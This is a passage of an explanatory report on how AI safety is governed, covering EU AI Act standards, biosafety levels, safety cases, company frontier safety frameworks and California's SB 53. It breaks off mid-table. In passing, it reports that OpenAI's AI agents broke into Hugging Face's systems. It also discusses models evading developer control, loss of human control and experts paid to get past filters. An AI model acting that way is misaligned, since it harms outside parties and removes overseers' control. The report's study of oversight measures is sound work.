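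JTC 21 had good reason to start from ISO and IEC texts. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard whole, and the European Commission prefers this where the text fits the law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit because, although it helps a company set up an AI management system, its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

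The JRC researchers explained that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and focus on how an organisation should run rather than on what a product must do. Some contain only guidance, which cannot support a legal presumption because a recommendation cannot be breached. Many modern systems, including generative AI, were also too new for the existing standards to cover.

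The researchers still found plenty to reuse. They thought a new quality standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and that ISO's general toolbox for conformity assessment would serve as a basis for assessing AI. Information-security controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family would protect the computers that AI runs on, but attacks such as poisoning a model's training data would need new requirements. For risk management, they recommended drawing on Europe's own product-safety standards.

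### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO 31000 closely. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It is mainly concerned with injury to patients and other people.

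Suppose that software for ranking job applicants wrongly marks down people over 50. For the company that sells it, the risk in the ISO 31000 sense is a lawsuit or a lost customer. ISO 31000 permits the company to insure itself, shift the liability to employers by contract, or accept the risk because the product is profitable, but none of these helps a 55-year-old who is wrongly denied an interview. If the company uses the ISO 14971 meaning and counts discrimination as a harm, it has to make such rejections less likely or less serious.

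JTC 21 chose the product-safety meaning of risk. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The provider looks for hazards in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates the risks, controls them and evaluates what remains. Some controls take priority over others, as in ISO 14971. Under that standard, a device maker must try a safer design before adding protective measures, and it may not rely on a warning label where either would work.

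Medical-device practice was less helpful for fundamental rights. Device makers have long experience of estimating how often a pump fails and how badly the failure injures someone, but there is no comparable record for unfair treatment by software, so JTC 21 had to write new guidance. Its definition of severity covers how many people's rights are at risk, whether the damage is reversible, and whether the people affected are under 18. The risk-management draft has an annex on setting acceptable limits for interference with rights and on variation in how rights are protected.

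JTC 21's European draft differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in whose harm counts, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment already requires a company to consider people outside it. The European draft also leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable, as ISO 14971 does. The provider's criteria must be objective, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels.

### What the quality standard took over

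JTC 21's quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the best case for examining reuse because it is finished and its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), labels many of its borrowings. The published text may differ from the draft in places.

The draft's chapter headings come from ISO's common outline, which ISO/IEC 42001 also uses, and from ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for medical devices. "Planning", "support" and "performance evaluation" are from the outline, while "management responsibility" and "product realization" are from ISO 13485. According to notes in the draft, the clauses on top managers' duties, quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001, and the short clause on recording faults and corrections is identical to the one there.

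In the draft standard, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. Software that employers like would therefore be of poor quality under the draft if it broke the Act's rules on data.

| Requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 13485 | prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The company chooses its own measures and criteria, and can omit this control if it gives a reason | Written plans with methods, acceptance criteria and, where relevant, reasons for the sample size | Written plans with numerical limits or other checkable criteria, covering intended use and foreseeable misuse |
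| Changes to the product | A new impact assessment when the company proposes a significant change | Review, verification and approval of a design change before it takes effect | Review of planned and unintended changes, with an option to document some changes in advance |
| Serious incidents | A plan for telling users, unless the company justifies omitting it | A procedure for telling regulators where the law requires it | A report to the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days |

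In all three rows, the draft is closer to the medical-device standard, which was written for companies that answer to a regulator. The reporting deadlines follow the Act, which gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents.

AI products change between audits, a problem that ISO/IEC 42001 handles poorly. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system keeps learning after release can document in advance the changes it expects, the tests each new version must pass and the limits it must stay within. Changes that the original assessment covered do not then trigger a new one. The FDA already accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI.

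Other parts of the draft have no close model in the ISO texts. One clause requires the provider to have a written strategy for complying with the law. The provider must choose a method for each essential requirement and justify its own measures with evidence wherever harmonised standards do not fully cover that requirement. The draft's comparison tables list no counterpart to this clause in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001.

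The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose rights a system could affect, starting before design begins. But the annex is guidance, and the main text recommends only that providers consider such consultation. An example in the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers about a system for recruiting or managing them, but examples in a standard aren't binding, so a provider could skip the consultation and still comply.

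Companies that already have a quality system can add the new requirements to it. A medical device maker, for example, would keep its ISO 13485 procedures and extend them, which is probably the cheapest way to reuse existing procedures.

### Late standards and a later law

The national standards bodies' vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month and called it the first standard to support the Act. Following the standard would give a presumption of conformity only after it was cited in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard, under a Commission decision.

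The other main standards are still drafts:

- *Risk management (prEN 18228).* JTC 21 finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before any public consultation, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports (ETUC is the European trade-union confederation). The Swedish standards body took comments from May until 1 July 2026, according to SIS's *prEN 18228* (2026). The German consultation is open until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
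- *Cybersecurity (prEN 18282).* The draft went out for consultation on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).
- *Trustworthiness, part 1 (prEN 18229-1).* This part includes the requirements for event logs. The Slovenian edition of the draft carries the date 1 July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).
- *Accuracy, bias and dataset quality (prEN 18229-2, 18283 and 18284).* JTC 21 was still working on all three in October 2025.

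Awkwardly, EN 18286 was finished first, although it requires a risk management system that complies with the Act. A provider can follow it in full and still have no harmonised method for managing risk, the part that matters most to the people affected.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that JTC 21's target for finishing had slipped from August 2025 into 2026. The JRC researchers had already noted in 2024 that the committee often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. This is predictable when a committee writes a new standard instead of adopting an existing one, because it has to argue about the contents from the beginning. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC made an exception and allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a successful consultation vote, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

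By then the delay threatened the law's timetable. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published that November, proposed postponing both. It tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, with final dates after which the duties would apply regardless. That would have given a private committee considerable influence over when the duties took effect. The Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

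According to the preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was harder than expected because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for checking products. Politics probably mattered too, because in July 2025 the heads of several large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

The duties could technically have started without the standards. The quality-management draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on its own technical solution, backed by a detailed risk assessment. But that company would have to prove every point itself, which is expensive for a small firm. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late or neglect fundamental rights, as the preamble reproduced by Springlex (2024) explains. The EU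 instead postponed the duties in 2026.

### Who decides questions of rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in "Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act" (2021) that standards bodies would probably do the real rule-making under the Act. They objected that these bodies had little experience with fundamental rights and were hard for the public to influence.

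For example, a provider trying to prevent bias in hiring software could make it shortlist the same share of male and female applicants, or make it equally likely to recognise a qualified man and a qualified woman. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, the software generally cannot do both. Choosing between them means deciding what fair treatment is, which a committee of engineers has no special authority to do.

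Critics also object to who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was. Outsiders do take part, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Reading the drafts can also cost money, and DIN sells the one on risk management from €173.40. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

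One argument for the system is that before 1985 legislators tried to write the technical detail themselves and could not keep up. Another is that the Commission keeps a good deal of control. It decides what to ask for, its officials observe the committee's meetings, and it reviews a finished standard before citing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, the Commission hires consultants in some other fields to judge whether standards are suitable, but does this itself for the AI Act.

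The defence works well for the format of an event log or the way to measure a system's accuracy, but it is much weaker for how many people a hiring tool may unfairly reject. The critics may be wrong about who decides this, because the risk-management draft leaves it to the provider. A company that sells hiring software would set its own limit, assess itself against it and sign its own declaration. Legislators could change this without writing test methods. They could require consultation with the people affected, or name the harms that no provider may accept in a given use and leave JTC 21 to work out how to measure them.

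## Methods borrowed from laboratories and hazardous plants: containment levels and safety cases

ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft European standard on risk management both let a company set its own limit on acceptable risk. Industries where one accident can kill dozens of people usually allow less freedom. AI developers have borrowed two methods from laboratories and hazardous plants. The first is the fixed scale that microbiologists use to match precautions to the organism they handle. The second is the safety case, a document in which the operator of an oil platform or a nuclear plant in Britain has to convince a regulator that the installation is safe enough to run.

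### The four laboratory levels

In 1984 two American health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health, published a manual that divides laboratories into four biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. Many of the precautions came from Fort Detrick, once the Army's biological-weapons laboratory, where staff had caught the diseases they were studying.

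| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food at the bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could throw droplets into the air |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in cabinets, two sets of doors, air that flows only inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits or sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out, a separate building or closed-off zone |

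A laboratory chooses its containment level by looking up the organism's risk group and then considering the work it has planned. The risk group depends on how ill the organism makes people, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. HIV is in the second-highest risk group, but a hospital can test patients' blood for it at level 2 because the virus does not normally spread through the air. Growing HIV in concentrated form requires level 3.

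The manual is only advice, but funding conditions and federal law make some precautions compulsory. An American institution that takes NIH money for genetic-engineering work must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms must also register with the federal government, which inspects them.

### Anthropic's copy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, or a model causing destruction on its own against its designers' intentions.

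The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic "modeled loosely" on the biosafety scale. ASL-1 was for systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots available at the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. If tests showed that a model had reached a higher level, Anthropic had to apply that level's stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

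Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at first used one number for both how dangerous a model was and what precautions it needed. Biologists keep the two apart, with risk groups for organisms and biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic later moved closer to the laboratory system by separating them too. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL Standards are sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them.

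The policy did produce safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models. To meet that standard, it had built classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed the company to develop them.

### A model's hazard is not known in advance

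Doctors have studied tuberculosis in patients for well over a century, so a technician who opens a tube of the bacteria knows what they can do. An AI developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain a dangerous ability, such as firing rockets.

Biologists also cannot always tell in advance how dangerous an organism will be. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus, in an attempt to make a contraceptive for mice, had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. In 2020 American officials advised laboratories to grow the new coronavirus only at biosafety level 3, before anyone knew how deadly it was.

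Biologists can be cautious with an unknown organism because stricter containment levels already exist, along with laboratories built to meet them. Anthropic did something similar at ASL-3, applying those safeguards to models it could not confidently place below the threshold. But it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later, so it had no finished higher level to use for a model that might need one.

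The tests also became harder to interpret. The original policy called for a safety margin of a factor of six in scale, so that the tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

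Biosafety laboratories also differ from AI developers in that they keep organisms such as the Ebola virus inside, away from the public. An AI developer earns its money by giving millions of people access to its model, so most of its safeguards have to work while the public is using the dangerous system.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the higher levels and its pledge to pause. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, part of Anthropic's reasoning was that the old thresholds created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so would trigger expensive duties. Biological laboratories have less scope to avoid such duties, because government agencies publish the risk groups and a laboratory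 can't move Ebola to a lower one to save money.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together. It had promised an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of models able to automate much of its own research, but it no longer commits to writing one. The Risk Reports cover some of the same material and resemble a safety case, with the large exception that Anthropic can report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

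### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, day-shift workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped, the night shift, who did not know this, started the pump without its safety valve, and the gas that leaked out exploded. The platform's walls could resist fire but not a blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the blaze. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the accommodation block while they waited for instructions.

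A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such visits were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended requiring each operator to identify its major hazards and show how it controlled them. He also wanted to move oversight from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated safety in other workplaces.

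Britain's nuclear industry had formally used safety cases since 1965, according to the University of York paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and large chemical plants had worked under a similar duty since the 1980s. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 extended the method to oil and gas platforms, which could not operate unless the regulator accepted their safety cases. An operator had to show that it had a sound management system, had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and had reduced the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

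British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but they had none before it either, so the record can't show how much the safety cases have helped to prevent another.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has four parts. The *claim* is a statement about the system's safety, and the *evidence* is the test results, records or analysis used to support it. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the *context* is the conditions under which the case holds.

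On a platform, for instance, an operator might claim that nobody can start a pump while it is under repair. The evidence could be records showing that staff lock the pump's power switch before every repair. The argument is that a locked switch prevents a start even if the next shift doesn't know about the repair, as long as the person doing the work holds the only key. The context is that the pump has no second power supply. Engineers often draw large cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite figures showing that, in 2014, this notation was used for about three-quarters of British military aircraft with safety cases.

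Suppose an AI developer claims that putting a new chatbot on its website will not significantly help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The context is one named version of the model, with its filters on and its underlying files kept private. The York researchers recommend covering development, deployment and the period after release, so the developer divides its claim into three, one for each stage.

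| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The model gives novices little practical help | A review of the training data, and a trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model | Later training that improves the model's laboratory skills |
| Deployment | Filters block the dangerous requests that it could still answer | Results from experts paid to get past the filters | A new trick that the experts did not try |
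| After release | Staff close a new gap before anyone can exploit it fully | Records of how fast staff responded in drills | Evidence that an attacker needs days instead of months |

The overall argument is that an attacker would have to defeat all three protections. If each fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if the filters and the monitoring rely on the same AI model, a single trick might defeat both, and the chance of all three failing could be closer to one in a hundred. The developer therefore needs evidence that each protection works and that they fail independently.

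People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reader of such a safety case can see that the model failed some hacking exercises, but not why that rules out an attack the exercises did not cover.

### The Nimrod and safety on paper

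In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft that had been in service for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft about a year and a half earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the crash, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, and that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. Almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without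 having read BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", written by people who knew the aircraft. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They add that an influential paper on AI safety cases nonetheless recommended reviewing a risk case alongside a safety case, and that the International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion.

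Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, criticizes safety cases more broadly, arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could fail. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries about how safety cases affect developers' thinking and would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence.

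Advocates reply that the Nimrod's problem was a badly written safety case. They say engineers should start the case when they start the design, use it to find hazards while they can still remove them, and keep revising it until the system is retired. Some also require engineers to list the strongest objections to the case's claims and answer each one. This is good advice, but like HACCP's defenders, the advocates blame failures on something other than the method, which makes the method's record hard to judge.

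### Safety cases for frontier AI

Work on applying the method to frontier AI grew quickly in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argued that a developer should be able to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, began sketching safety cases. AISI thought it was enough to show that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Stronger models would need other arguments. One sketch rests on the claim that the safeguards around a model would stop it from causing serious harm even if it tried.

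Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work begins too late. A developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and, having found little, argues that the model is safe. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, with tests as an additional check. People justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but the York researchers also argue that this record doesn't support AI developers who borrow the name and leave out the techniques.

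After serious incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began making the safety argument at an earlier stage, before a major training run. In July, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

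On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues certain frontier training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

The guidelines cover how OpenAI trains a model to behave well, how it contains the model during training, and how it monitors what the model does. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains the procedure:

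- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI has a plan ready to pause every affected run.

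The dissent report is a direct answer to Leveson's criticism, and the plan for pausing runs makes it harder for an outdated case to stay in force. Brundage and colleagues similarly want AI audit findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

The greater weakness is that OpenAI decides whether to accept its own safety case. After Piper Alpha, an outside regulator could keep a platform shut, but the three people with a veto at OpenAI all work for the company that wants to train the model. An internal oversight committee can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it, but neither can reject it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes extending the veto to the board and technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but doubts that they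 would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in October that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

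By 18 November, seven weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI reported that it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. By contrast, British offshore platform operators, who already understood most of their equipment, had until late 1995 to get their cases accepted under the 1992 regulations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines inside a network with no connection to the internet. These nested barriers resemble a biosafety laboratory more closely than Anthropic's levels did, though they apply only during research.

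### Why failure rates transfer poorly

Many industrial safety cases include numbers. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, applies to electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as a controller that shuts a valve when pressure rises. It defines four safety integrity levels, and a continuously running system at the third must average less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

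Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware because parts wear out at random and manufacturers record how often. Proving the rate by testing alone is much harder. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it survives *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*), so engineers need about 3/λ hours with no failures to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ. For the third level, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years on a single machine.

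A chatbot with ten million users would log that many hours after each person had used it for three hours. But this calculation assumes that failures come at random, that somebody notices each one, and that tomorrow's use resembles today's. Attackers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, and an input that works on one copy will often work on every copy. Developers also keep changing the model, and each change means counting the hours again from zero.

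For ordinary software, IEC 61508 prescribes working methods, such as writing a precise specification and checking the code against it, rather than relying on failure rates, because software faults are design mistakes. A learned system has no such specification for most of what it does, and nobody can trace a particular behaviour to a line of code. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at every integrity level except the lowest. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative techniques to be difficult to apply to frontier AI, although they see value in common industry standards to support the developers' own safety levels.

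An ISO/IEC committee published guidance on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It sorts AI techniques by whether engineers can apply the existing functional-safety standards in full, can fill the gaps with other methods, or have no adequate method yet. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that has no influence on them. The committee has been working on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain requirements.

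One of the report's main suggestions is to put a conventional safeguard around the AI. A factory can let a learned system steer a robot arm if a light barrier cuts the power whenever someone steps too close. Engineers can calculate the barrier's failure rate. A general-purpose model has no equivalent safeguard for most of the harm it could do, because recognising a dangerous answer takes judgement. OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers and automated investigators, which are also learned systems, so its safety cases need evidence about how both the monitors and the models fail.

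## Company safety frameworks that became legal duties

OpenAI wrote its own rules for training runs and can change them at any time. Since 2025, the EU and several American states have been turning such company policies into legal duties. American electricity companies went through a similar change between 1968 and 2007, as voluntary rules written by their engineers became law.

### How the electricity industry's rules became law

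On 9 November 1965, a badly set relay at a power station in Ontario started a blackout that cut off about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Congress considered giving a federal agency authority over the grid's reliability. The utilities preferred to oversee it themselves, and on 1 June 1968 they founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), with nine regional organisations. The industry's guides to planning and operating the grid remained voluntary.

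New York City lost power in July 1977, and Congress responded with the first reliability provisions in federal law. According to NERC, these only let the government propose voluntary standards, and it never proposed any.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim, while a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. The failure spread until about 50 million people had no electricity. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine it. Bills to make the rules compulsory had circulated since the late 1990s, and Congress passed one as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

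Much of the old arrangement survived. NERC's operating policies and planning standards became the basis for the first standards after the blackout, as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2* confirms. Any organisation could apply to run the new system, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC in 2006, so the existing staff largely carried on. Industry engineers still draft the standards in committees, and the industry still votes on them.

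The law's main addition was to give a government agency, FERC, the power to reject standards. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC proposes a standard and FERC either approves it or sends it back. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise and can't rewrite a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a given subject. NERC must be independent of the companies it regulates and needs FERC's approval to change its own procedures. NERC can fine companies, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also fine them directly. FERC's *Enforcement Reliability* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day.

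In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 industry-written standards that NERC had proposed (FERC, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, 2007). Many of the others were "fill-in-the-blank" standards, which told regional organisations to set their own criteria, and FERC wanted to see the criteria first. The approved standards became enforceable that June. In 2010, after industry voters rejected a change FERC had ordered, FERC told NERC to change its voting rules so that a ballot could not block such an order.

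No North American blackout since 2003 has been as large as that year's, although better equipment may be part of the reason. The standards also had gaps. After a freeze shut down power plants in Texas in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended protecting plants against the cold, but NERC issued only a voluntary guideline. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to another winter storm in February 2021, when millions of homes lost power. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

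### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

AI developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks without a disaster to prompt them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three use different terms but follow much the same plan, in which the company tests new models for a few dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold.

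Governments first tried to get more companies to adopt safety frameworks voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

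That promise was strong, but the signatories faced no penalty for breaking it, and several missed the Paris deadline. The commitments were more successful at spreading the framework format. Only three companies had published frameworks before Seoul, and Williams and Freund counted 12 in 2026.

### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, those that could harm society on a large scale) and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. They published it on 10 July 2025 after taking comments from about a thousand participants.

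A company that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to writing a framework much like those developers already had. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The company must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and must often bring in outside evaluators.

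Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

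### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. Newsom signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law adopts key elements of the experts' report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

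California's legislators acknowledged that they took the idea of published safety frameworks from industry. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they find that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient.

The framework duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as by evading its developer's control. The company must:

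- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so FERC might have called it a fill-in-the-blank standard. It lists ten subjects the framework must address, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that developers only have to describe whether and how they manage the risks. For instance, a company must address its use of outside assessors, but could presumably write that it does not use any.

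An earlier draft of the bill required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audits to satisfy opponents. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered, and a power company can owe as much for one day of one violation. Anthropic supported the bill, while two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

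### What happened to thresholds and incident reports

The company frameworks, the EU Code and California's SB 53 all use capability thresholds, but the thresholds have different consequences in each. The version of Anthropic's policy below dates from May 2025, shortly before the Code and SB 53.

| | Anthropic's policy | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | The company, for each of the four named risks | The company |
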